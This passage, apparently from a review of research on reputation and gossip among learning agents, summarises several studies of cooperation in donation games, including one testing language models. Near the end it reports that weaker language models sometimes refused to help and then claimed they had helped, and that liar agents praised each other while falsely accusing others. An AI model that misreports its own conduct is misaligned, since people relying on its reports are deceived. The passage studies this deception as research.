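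Without reputations, agents gathered up to 67 apples each per episode early in training. By the end, they had learned to strip the patches and gathered only about 50. With reputations, they gathered more than 110 at every radius, even zero, so most of the improvement didn't depend on gossip. Gossip mainly helped agents make the apples last, and made the results more similar across runs.

Unlimited sharing produced the highest yield but the lowest equality. Wu and Silva argue that equality was low because everybody could recognise an agent with a bad reputation, so it suffered repeated time-outs and might never get a chance to recover. In support of this, agents aimed the beam at badly rated targets most consistently when opinions reached everyone. Limiting sharing to a radius of 5 kept most of the gains in sustainability without this loss of equality.

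These experiments test private opinions and local knowledge, but the network changes constantly. Agents always report their opinions truthfully, never misread what they see, and judge others by rules fixed in advance.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed network and let agents learn how to rate others. Their 400 agents sat on a square grid. Each chose one action towards all four of its neighbours, then rated them. An agent's reputation was a running average of its neighbours' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method, called LR2, multiplies an agent's payoff by

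β + (1 − β) × its reputation.

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half its payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it. In one set of runs, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 or more and defectors less than 0.1. Suppose an agent gets 1 per neighbour from mutual cooperation and 1.3 from defecting on a cooperator. After the adjustment for reputation, the cooperator gets about 0.88 and the defector at most 0.72. As in *Gossip Agents*, an agent gets more by cooperating than by defecting, even if neighbours keep cooperating with a defector.

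Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could see reputations but reputations didn't affect payoffs. The table shows the final share of cooperative actions in two prisoner's dilemmas. Defecting instead of cooperating gains an agent 0.1 per neighbour in one and 0.3 in the other, whatever the neighbour does.

| What the agents have | Defecting gains 0.1 | Defecting gains 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
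| Neighbours' past actions only | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations as information | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations that also change payoffs | 100% | 98% |

So information alone was enough only when agents had little to gain by defecting. In theory, two fixed partners who punish defection permanently could cooperate at a δ as low as 0.09 in the easier game and 0.23 in the harder one. The agents probably failed to cooperate in the harder game because such a strategy is difficult to learn, not because agents who already follow it lack incentives to cooperate.

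Agents on the grid could choose ratings that served their own interests, so this experiment doesn't assume honest ratings. However, the training also penalised agents for disagreeing with others who rated the same neighbour. A small penalty worked best. In the hardest game tested, cooperation was lowest when agreement counted as much as payoffs. Agreement alone therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation among agents who are still learning whom to rate as good.

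### Learning without a bonus

Learning agents can cooperate without any reward for reputation if somebody supplies reliable public ratings. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied agents who play the donation game with random partners and see a partner's rating with probability q. They treat partners with unknown ratings as good. Under image scoring, helping good recipients and refusing bad ones is a stable outcome of learning exactly when

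δq > c/b.

If b = 2c and donors see 80% of ratings, δ must be above 0.625. Apart from discounting, this is the condition that Kim and Murase found for evolving populations when errors are rare. The simulation avoided the main weakness of image scoring because its agents were programmed to refuse bad recipients and learned only how to treat good ones.

The researchers also tested the leading eight norms. Each norm's cooperative strategy is stable when δ > c/b, provided donors see nearly all ratings. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn any of these eight strategies. Withholding help was enough to sustain cooperation here, but the ratings were public and the researchers chose the norm.

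Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed these supports as well. Agents trained with their method, COOPER, learn both how to judge others and how to treat them from the game's payoffs alone. They pass opinions along a fixed network but play with random partners. Song and colleagues avoid LR2's adjustment partly because it also scales losses. An agent that loses 0.3 by helping a defector bears the whole loss if its reputation is 1, but only half if its reputation is 0.

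Helping added 0.5 to the recipient's payoff and took 0.3 from the donor's. On networks with a few well-connected hubs, groups of 10 cooperated 73% of the time, while groups of 30 and 60 reached 40% and 34% after the same number of training steps. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip arrives too slowly in larger groups. The average distance between two agents is about 1.6 links in groups of 10, 2.5 in groups of 30 and 3 in groups of 60. Longer training might also have increased cooperation in the larger groups.

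Without gossip, cooperation fell noticeably, and without direct experience it never developed. Cooperation also depended on agents' initial opinions. In groups of 10, it reached 73% when agents began with neutral opinions but only 38% when they began with the best possible opinion of everybody.

The agents did not always learn norms that a designer would choose. On fully connected networks, an agent's opinion of a partner fell after the agent itself had helped and rose after it had refused. Two such agents both help in one period and both refuse in the next, so each earns 0.2 every other period. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gains nothing. But under the two-player rule they give, an agent could exploit its partner by defecting all the time. The partner would still help every other period, and the agent would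 earn 0.5 each time without ever helping.

Song and colleagues assume that gossip is truthful. In their experiment, news must travel through neighbours, but agents have no fixed partners, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when agents depend on particular neighbours for help.

Learning is difficult in these games because an action affects the agent's later payoff through a long chain of other agents' reactions, and ordinary learning methods use only the payoff at the end. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a method that models each link in the chain. The learner estimates from public observations how others rate gifts and respond to ratings, then multiplies these effects. Suppose giving one more unit improves the recipient's message by 0.8, each unit of improvement raises the giver's reputation by 0.5, and a later partner gives 0.9 more per unit of reputation. The giver then receives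 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 more units from that partner, so the extra gift is worthwhile if b is more than about 2.8 times c. The full calculation adds up such effects over all later meetings and all routes through other agents.

The researchers placed one learner with two agents whose strategies were fixed. One agent always defected, and the other gave more when both its own and its partner's reputations were high. The learner also chose what to say about the others and did not have to be truthful. The learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation without any bonus. Learners trained with standard methods or LR2 ended up giving almost nothing.

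When each agent could act as donor to any other agent only once, which ruled out direct reciprocation, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still varied its gifts by recipient, but its messages no longer depended on what others had done. Social reciprocation alone therefore gave it much less reason to send informative messages. Because the other agents never changed their strategies, the experiment shows that one agent can learn to act within an existing reputation system, but it does not show that a population of learners can create one.

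### Language models that gossip in words

Language models can reason about reputation before they have any experience of the game. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models play the donation game with instructions to pursue their own long-run payoff. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor. In the version with gossip, the recipient sent all agents a written comment on the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.

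The researchers tested four chat models and four models they class as reasoning models, all released in 2024 or 2025. These are the shares of donors who helped in the game without a fixed end, with δ = 0.99:

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
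| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, though results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely over the five runs. The scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times per run, so the models were mostly responding to the description of the game and a few comments, not to long experience of being punished.

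The reasoning models followed the theory quite closely. They never helped without gossip, and mostly refused even with gossip when the game had a known last round. They helped more when δ was higher. Some chat models helped even when it didn't serve their interests. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models tended to comment neutrally.

Written comments helped the models cooperate. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a 0 or a 1 as a message, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents which number meant good. Even with that convention, several models did worse than with written comments. A written comment can explain why an agent refused to help, but the only witness to a justified refusal in this game is the agent that was refused, which has little reason to defend the donor.

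Some tests involved lying. In one, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents compared these messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents who repeatedly refused, so they earned more on average than the two liars. In another test, donors could report on their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest, while weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had helped.

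Every message in these tests reached every agent, so no agent could block news as the centre of a star network can. The agents had no permanent neighbours and saw their own dealings without error. The experiment therefore tests self-interest, private experience and lies, but not local communication on a network.

RepuNet is a 2025 reputation system for language-model agents. According to Zhu and colleagues, its designers placed altruistic agents in the population from the start. Cooperation in such a population doesn't show that self-interested agents would begin to cooperate on their own.
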